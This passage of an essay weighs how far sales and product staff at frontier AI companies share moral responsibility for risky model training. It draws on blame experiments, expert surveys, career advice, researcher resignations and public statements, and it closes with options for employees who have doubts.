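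Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a way to calculate each player's responsibility from how much their choice raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose the probability starts at 40%, rises to 50% when the first player delegates, and reaches 100% when the partner chooses the unfair split. The first player caused 10 of the 60 percentage points of increase and so bears a sixth of the responsibility. If everyone knew that this partner was usually unfair, delegating might raise the probability to 90%, and the first player would bear five sixths. This measure explained punishments better than measures based on outcomes or intentions.

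If spending on training is predictable, the account executive would therefore bear some responsibility, but only a tiny share, because a single contract barely changes the probability that a large company will train its next model. Under this measure, nobody is responsible if the bad result never happens, so a company that gambled recklessly and got lucky would bear no responsibility.

The games also differ from sales work because the first player could have chosen the fair result and gave up that power, whereas an account executive never had the power to decide whether to train a model. The first player is more like a chief executive who sets a goal and leaves researchers to achieve it. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) distinguishes people who decide on a goal from people who carry it out, and suggests that observers may blame the second group because they know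 what they are trying to achieve and directly cause the result. An account executive neither sets the goal nor carries it out, so these experiments may be better evidence of how people would divide blame between chief executives and researchers than of how they would blame sales staff.

Commercial staff could also be blamed too much. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* reports that selfish players escaped some punishment by acting through an intermediary who could not produce a fair result, and that the intermediary was punished more. If an executive decides to release an unsafe product and a product manager announces it, the public might blame the manager, who couldn't change the decision.

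### When one person's choice seems not to matter

An account executive may feel free to close a deal if they think a colleague would close it anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how this kind of thinking affects behaviour. They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of a healthy mouse. In one condition, each person decided alone whether one mouse would die. In the other, people decided in groups of eight without knowing what the others had chosen, and all eight of the group's mice died if at least one person took the money.

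A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups, and every group's mice died. A person's choice affected the mice only if the other seven all refused the money. If each of the seven had a 50% chance of refusing, there was a 1 in 128 chance that they all would. People who thought they were less likely to make a difference were more likely to take the money.

Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups, one selfish choice was enough to stop the donations. When people repeated the experiment, those in groups became more selfish, while those deciding alone did not. In a version where people chose one after another, almost nobody chose the donation once someone earlier in the group had been selfish. A sales team could develop the same habit if each new employee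 saw everyone else already selling.

Distance from the harm may also make it easier to take part. Paharia and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which participants were more willing to help give someone electric shocks if another person administered them. Their own survey asked 743 people about hiring an underpaid cleaner, either through a firm at $6.50 an hour or directly at $7. People who saw only one of these offers were slightly more willing to hire through the firm, though this difference could have been chance. People who saw both preferred to hire directly.

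It isn't obvious that the people in groups of eight behaved worse. Someone who was sure that another member would take the money could have taken €10 and given it to charity without any more mice dying. But some would say that agreeing to a killing is wrong even if it will happen anyway. The experiment shows that people act differently when they feel replaceable, but not whether being replaceable excuses them. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses and went to prison, said the company would have found someone else to do it, "but that doesn't excuse it".

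The excuse is also less accurate in sales than in the mouse experiment, where a second person's choice made no difference to the mice once one person had taken the money. Revenue adds up, so a second contract can pay for more training even if the first has already paid for some, unless a colleague would have made the same sale.

### Why these judgments don't settle what is deserved

People who saw only one version of the drug company case judged the direct price rise more harshly than the sale, but those who saw both versions thought the sale was worse. Paharia and colleagues argue that the first group's leniency toward the sale is a bias, because it persists when people know that the company had full knowledge and control. They admit that comparing cases can also mislead people, by drawing attention to whatever is easiest to compare, such as the price of a pill.

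Consistent judgments could also be wrong, or could serve some purpose other than fairness. Punishing whoever makes the final decision might be a practical way to discourage harm, since that person is often easy to identify and could have stopped it, but this would not show that people who helped earlier deserve less blame. Philosophers who disagree about whether an accomplice must make a difference to the outcome could accept all these results and still disagree.

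### What AI experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is responsible for addressing 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts rated seven kinds of organisation or group from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

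For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Users and the wider public mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts thought these groups were the most vulnerable. Companies that provide computing power or data also scored fairly low, even though developers can't train models without them. The survey did not ask about jobs within a company, but if the experts judged individuals the same way, they might hold researchers more responsible than the sales staff whose work helps pay for the computing.

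The survey also defines responsibility differently from blame. Its rating combined how far an actor should lead efforts to address a risk, how well equipped it is to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. An account executive could contribute a good deal to the harm and still score low because they can't make a model safer. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreements about responsibility largely reflect values, such as how much weight to give to distant causes. If so, surveying more experts would not settle whether selling is too far from training to matter.

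The experts chose to take part and may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Companies often don't mention the risks that worried the experts most. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, found that 85% of general-purpose AI developers publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Sales staff who rely on their companies' public documents may therefore learn little about the danger most relevant to their complicity. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was publicly listed when the researchers chose the companies in December 2025.

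80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, compiled by Hilton (2023), comes closer to the question of individual jobs. The organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities, and 11 replied. One wrote that the main effect of capabilities work is to speed up the destruction of everything. Another thought people worry too much about speeding up AI, since one engineer usually has little effect on it and can easily do enough good to outweigh that effect. A third compared adding one person to the field with adding one author to the roughly 6,000 at a major machine learning conference.

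Two of the experts mentioned work close to commercial jobs, and both were critical of it. One generally favoured junior technical jobs at AI companies because they teach useful skills, but thought that fundraising, or publicity that creates hype, was probably bad unless the person really supported the company's views on safety. The other considered it unacceptable to make AI companies look "super profitable", because this would encourage more people to start them.

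These replies date from 2023, before customers covered most of Anthropic's costs. Its sales staff now do some of what fundraisers did then, though one contract brings in far less than a funding round. The expert who worried about profitability might object to sales even more, since a record sales quarter is good publicity for the industry. But 11 replies are too few to show what most experts think, and 80,000 Hours asked which jobs people should take, not how much to blame those who take them.

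### An experiment that could compare the jobs

None of these studies measured how people judge sales or product staff at an AI company. A new experiment could vary only a person's job, keeping the harm and their contribution to it the same. Participants might read about Alex, who knows the arguments about AI risk, earns $400,000 a year and brings forward the training of a dangerous model by three hours. In one version, Alex is an account executive who brings in $10 million of sales. In another, Alex is an engineer who makes training about 0.2% more efficient, which has roughly the same effect under the assumptions used earlier. In a third, Alex is a growth product manager whose new sign-up page also brings in $10 million.

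Some participants should read one version and others all three, because the drug company experiments had different results depending on whether people could compare versions. In those experiments, the smallest difference between ratings of direct and indirect harm among people who read only one version was about 0.8 points on the 10-point scale. The new experiment would need roughly 230 people for each job to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

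Participants may also assume that an engineer understands the danger better or has more power to stop the training, even if the story says that all three know the same and have equally little control. The researchers should therefore ask participants how much they think Alex knew, intended and controlled. If people blame the engineer more only when they read a single version, they may be showing the same bias as in the drug company experiments. If they still blame the engineer more after comparing all three versions, they may really think that building a dangerous model is worse than helping to pay for it.

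## Statements by staff, companies, advisers and critics

Hardly any salespeople at frontier AI companies have said publicly whether they think their work is wrong. Researchers, career advisers and campaigners have made most of the arguments, usually about engineers. Some of these arguments apply less strongly to people who sell models than to people who train them, and a few apply more strongly.

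### Refusing every job at a frontier AI company

Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells people who joined AI companies to make them safer that they are deluded and should quit. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of them have taken such jobs for that reason. She thinks joining made some sense when the companies were small. She argues that one new employee now can't influence a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and a race to win, and that the company will change the employee instead.

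Most of Elmore's criticism doesn't apply to an account executive who never hoped to reform the company, but two of her points apply to sales staff at least as much as to safety researchers. She thinks the real harm of these jobs is that they keep people from speaking out about the danger, because they have signed confidentiality agreements or defer to their friends. Salespeople have another reason to keep quiet, because customers might read the criticism. She also thinks it is hazardous for ordinary people to invest in AI companies, because it ties their own success to the companies' success. Shares and commission also tie the success of sales staff to that of their company.

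When a commenter asked what would happen if effective altruists left the companies en masse, Elmore answered that almost nothing at the companies would change. Another commenter wondered why the companies paid so much for people who weren't helping. A third suggested that they might be failing to make AI safer while still helping to build "commercially lucrative AI". If so, commercial staff do more harm than the safety researchers Elmore was criticising, because their job is to bring in revenue. But if one more resignation changes almost nothing at the company, most of the good in quitting must come from what the person does next. Elmore hopes people who leave will speak out and press for regulation, and someone who takes a sales job outside AI and stays silent about it does much less good by leaving.

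Owen Cotton-Barratt, who thought the post overstated its case, replied that working at an AI company can give people expertise and a better platform for warning about AI. This is truer of researchers than of sales staff, since a former account executive could say a lot about what the company promised its customers but little about whether a model is safe.

Other critics who reject all jobs at these companies have mostly been responding to software engineers. They argue that much of the companies' safety research helps to justify building bigger models, and that the most reckless company sets the pace for the rest. If the most reckless company does set the pace, winning a bank as a customer for a careful company does good mainly when it takes money from the reckless one.

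A flat refusal also depends on the premise that every frontier AI company is doing wrong. Elmore believes that nobody should keep training bigger models before knowing that it will be safe. If she is right, they all are doing wrong, and selling for the best of them is no defence. Someone who thinks that training can be acceptable with good enough precautions has to judge whether the particular company's are.

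### Refusing unless the company earns trust

80,000 Hours judges sales, marketing and product jobs by whether you trust a company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". It is less strict about some other jobs. For example, it guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is beneficial however responsible the company is, but that the benefit of communications work depends on the company. A security engineer at a careless company still makes theft less likely, whereas a marketer or account executive there can only make the company more successful.

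80,000 Hours suggests judging a company by actions that require some sacrifice, such as large expenditures, rather than by its statements. It warns that most managers will honestly describe the good they think the company does, but companies select people who believe in their decisions. Applicants for sales jobs have particular reason to be careful, because their interviewers are good at selling.

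80,000 Hours last substantially updated this advice in August 2024, and some of its evidence is out of date. The guide cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a careful company leading the industry, since it seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. Anthropic has since dropped the policy's commitment to pause. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training in 2026, which is the kind of costly sign the guide recommends looking for. Customers also cover far more of Anthropic's spending than they did in 2024, so the guide's warning about indirect contributions now applies more strongly.

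80,000 Hours also discloses a tie to Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose cofounder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a reason to check what 80,000 Hours says in Anthropic's favour, though its advice to avoid most jobs there does not favour the company.

Some critics think 80,000 Hours is less strict in practice. Its job board described its jobs as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, and one critic objected that these included IT support at OpenAI and a technical product manager job at Anthropic. The product manager would quickly build prototypes to learn how AI models could solve users' problems. 80,000 Hours removed an engineering job at OpenAI that the critic had also complained about, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting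 had, but it kept most of the other jobs the critic had named.

That decision separates capabilities work from everything else, whereas the guide separates jobs that aim to reduce catastrophic risk from jobs that mainly help the company succeed. By the guide's test, the product manager job needed as much justification as the engineering one, and an applicant who saw it on a handpicked list could easily have missed that.

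### Selling to keep a careful company at the front

Anthropic's leaders argue that a careful company can do more good at the front of the field than behind it, and it can't stay there without customers. 80,000 Hours suggests that, besides doing safety research and influencing rivals and governments, such a company could use early, safe models to improve computer security, test its own systems for danger and warn others credibly about what it found.

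OpenAI argues that early releases give society time to adapt. This argument depends partly on the idea that holding back would let chips accumulate, making a sudden leap in AI capabilities possible later. 80,000 Hours points out that Sam Altman has undermined it by pursuing large ventures to build more computing power. A similar objection applies to an account executive, whose sales help pay for more chips. They can still say that customers learn about AI by using it, but not that their sales leave fewer chips for a later leap.

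More capable models might also be safer themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that executives at both companies have argued that their more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But she adds that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does go wrong, so a model that fails less often is not necessarily less risky.

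Some people who worry about AI have joined Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving to work there, and his essay about the move also discusses AI companies as workplaces for people focused on safety. In July 2026 he signed a public statement calling for the ability to slow AI down, so joining a company doesn't have to mean supporting how fast it develops AI. But Carlsmith is on Anthropic's technical staff. Someone in a technical job may be able to make AI safer through their own work even if the company as a whole does harm, while an account executive's work does good only if the company does.

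This argument excuses a salesperson only if the good their sales do outweighs the extra training those sales pay for. Suppose half of an account executive's extra sales would otherwise have gone to a rival with the same margins and spending habits. For every $2 the sales add to training at the careful company, they take $1 from training at the rival. Ignoring other effects, the sales reduce total risk only if a dollar of training at the rival is more than twice as dangerous as a dollar of training at the careful company. If only a tenth of the sales would have gone to the rival, it has to be more than ten times as dangerous.

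The careful company's safety research and influence lower that bar, but the bar rises if losing customers makes the rival hurry. The company must also be willing to use its position, for example by giving up some of its lead when a model looks dangerous, because a company that will never risk falling behind can do little with its lead.

An account executive who says their sales are too small to do harm can't also say that they are helping to save the world, because one contract barely changes either how fast Anthropic trains its models or how much influence Anthropic has.

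### When the careful company is part of the problem

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nolan. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If several companies believe this about one another, each has a reason to speed up, and a careful company's concern about safety helps cause the race.

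Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Sales staff contribute to the commercial pressure.

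Coxon's resignation also makes it harder for commercial staff to claim ignorance. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that his post had 159 million views. Anyone who sells Claude today has probably heard that some of the people who build it think it could lead to human extinction. They may not believe it. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that sceptics have seen such warnings from AI companies as a way to make products seem powerful, although Coxon said his was no "marketing stunt". But disbelief is a good excuse only for someone who has looked into the reasons for the warning.

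In late November another former researcher, Zarkesh (2026), criticised Anthropic more gently in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh describes joining in October 2024, rising to lead a research infrastructure team, and leaving partly out of doubt that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. Zarkesh believes that the company's founders were sincere, but argues that people who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the front without speeding anyone up, and by the time of the letter it considered it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

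Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, under which it does not keep a business customer's data after processing it, but then reversed the decision. Zarkesh cites this as an example of a safety policy giving way to competition. Keeping records presumably makes misuse easier to detect, but a bank may not want its supplier to have them. The sales team would probably have been among the first to hear customers object. If it passed those objections on, it contributed to risk more directly than it did by bringing in revenue.

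Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has a reason to believe the worst of its competitors, because the better they look, the harder it is to justify going fast to beat them. Account executives have an even more obvious reason, since they compete with OpenAI for the same banks and it is easier to sell against a company you think is dangerous. That makes sales staff poorly placed to judge the case for selling Claude, which depends on how much more dangerous the rival is.

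Rivals can also become more careful, in which case taking customers from them does less good. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch", because a shared measure could help companies agree on how fast to go, but accepts that OpenAI may expect the measure to favour it.

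Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving researchers to safety. But the letter objects to the company's record as a whole, including the pressure it has put on OpenAI and Google to race. Such judgements are hard to check. A former employee who has spent months talking to the company's critics may have learned something that current employees can't see, or may have picked up different biases.

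On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Signatories include Elmore and the complicity theorist Christopher Kutz. The statement does not address whether Anthropic's employees are complicit.

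The charge about branding applies most directly to commercial work. An account executive who tells a bank that Anthropic is the safe choice is repeating the claim that the signatories reject. If the signatories are right, the executive is helping to mislead the customer, which would be wrong even if the sale paid for no training. Account executives can avoid this by describing the product's specific safeguards without claiming that the company is safe.

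An unsafe company can still be safer than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". An account executive might accept both judgments. Being the best alternative is a reason to win customers from rivals, but it doesn't justify bringing in customers who would otherwise have bought no AI.

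### Why commercial staff are rarely heard

Coxon, Zarkesh and Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over advertising, were researchers. Finance and product leaders such as Sarah Friar and Fidji Simo also speak publicly, but on behalf of their company.

The best evidence about what ordinary commercial staff think is the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement in which employees of AI companies support building the ability to slow AI development deliberately. The copy that akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July 2026 lists 1,134 signatories, 867 of them by name. Nine have job titles in sales or the wider "go-to-market" team, six at Anthropic and three at OpenAI. They include two account executives and Anthropic's head of sales to small and medium-sized businesses. The real number is probably higher, since many signatories gave no job title and others stayed anonymous.

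These nine people sell AI and also want the world to be able to slow it down. A Catholic moral theologian might take this wish as a sign that they don't intend any haste. None of the nine left a comment explaining how they think about their work. Among the 70 people who did comment, the closest to commercial staff are two Google employees whose titles suggest they work with customers. One wanted to "take some time to check and act on the risks", and the other didn't want the demands of capital markets alone to shape AI.

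Researchers are harder to replace than account executives, which gives them much more protection if they publicly criticise their company's strategy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the most sought-after researchers have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let them criticise strategy in public. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

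Researchers can describe commercial pressure as they feel it, but they may not know who sets sales targets or how often salespeople ask for an earlier release. The silence of sales staff does not show what they believe, since some may be afraid to speak, while others may see nothing wrong with their work or may never have thought that the argument applied to them.

### What an employee with doubts can do

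An account executive can refuse particular customers, but a colleague may take over the account. If there is a four in five chance that someone else will close a $5 million contract, refusing it costs the company $1 million in revenue on average. Anthropic spent an average of about 40 cents on development compute per dollar of revenue in early 2026, and at that rate the refusal would leave $400,000 less for training. Refusing a customer who seems likely to misuse the model could matter more, if it also persuades colleagues not to sell to that customer.

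Sales staff can keep selling but refuse some ways of doing it. Account executives add less deployment pressure if they don't promise unreleased models by a fixed date, and less lock-in if they don't push customers into long contracts. Neither choice does much to reduce the money that goes to training.

Objecting inside the company also leaves the revenue untouched, but it might change how the company behaves. 80,000 Hours thinks criticism is usually far more powerful when it comes from someone who is very good at their job, and warns that arguing badly can make the case for caution look weak. This is awkward in sales, where the people most likely to be heard are those who bring in the most money. But commercial staff can make a business case for caution to executives who have stopped listening to the moral one, for example by reporting that a bank wants more testing before it will use a new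 model.

Employees can also use their objections as an excuse for staying. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested that employees publicly commit to "red lines", events that would make them leave. An account executive, for example, might commit to leaving if the company told customers that a model had passed safety tests it hadn't finished. It is best to choose such a line before a large commission depends on ignoring it.

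Someone who discovers serious wrongdoing can report it to the authorities. Sales staff are unlikely to see secret test results, but they see contracts, presentations and promises to customers, so they are well placed to notice if the company misleads people about safety. A report might lead to a penalty or a safer release, which could matter far more than one person's sales. Reporting is also risky. Curi reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Anyone thinking of copying documents should therefore talk to a lawyer first.

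Leaving ends only a person's future contribution. If they sell $10 million a year, the earlier estimate for 2026 implies that leaving slows training by about 23 minutes a year, or not at all if their replacement sells as much.

A salesperson who leaves for a less careful rival could do more harm there than in the old job. As one alternative, 80,000 Hours suggests working for companies that build AI products without advancing frontier models. But many of these products run on Claude or ChatGPT's models, so selling them still sends some money to the companies that train those models.

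People who stay can give away part of what they earn. In the same example, $2 million of the sales would not happen without the account executive, and those sales add about $800,000 a year to training. If the account executive earns $400,000 and gives $100,000 to groups that reduce AI risk, each donated dollar has to do eight times as much good as a dollar of training does harm to offset that harm. This is possible, since far more money goes into training than into reducing the risk, but nobody can measure the good or the harm well enough to be sure. Giving does not undo the contribution to training, so on Lepora and Goodin's view the person would still be complicit, though perhaps justified.

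Giving away money can also make it harder to quit. 80,000 Hours advises staff at AI companies to stay financially and psychologically ready to leave. An account executive who lives on much less than they earn can save enough to live on for a year without work before giving the rest away.
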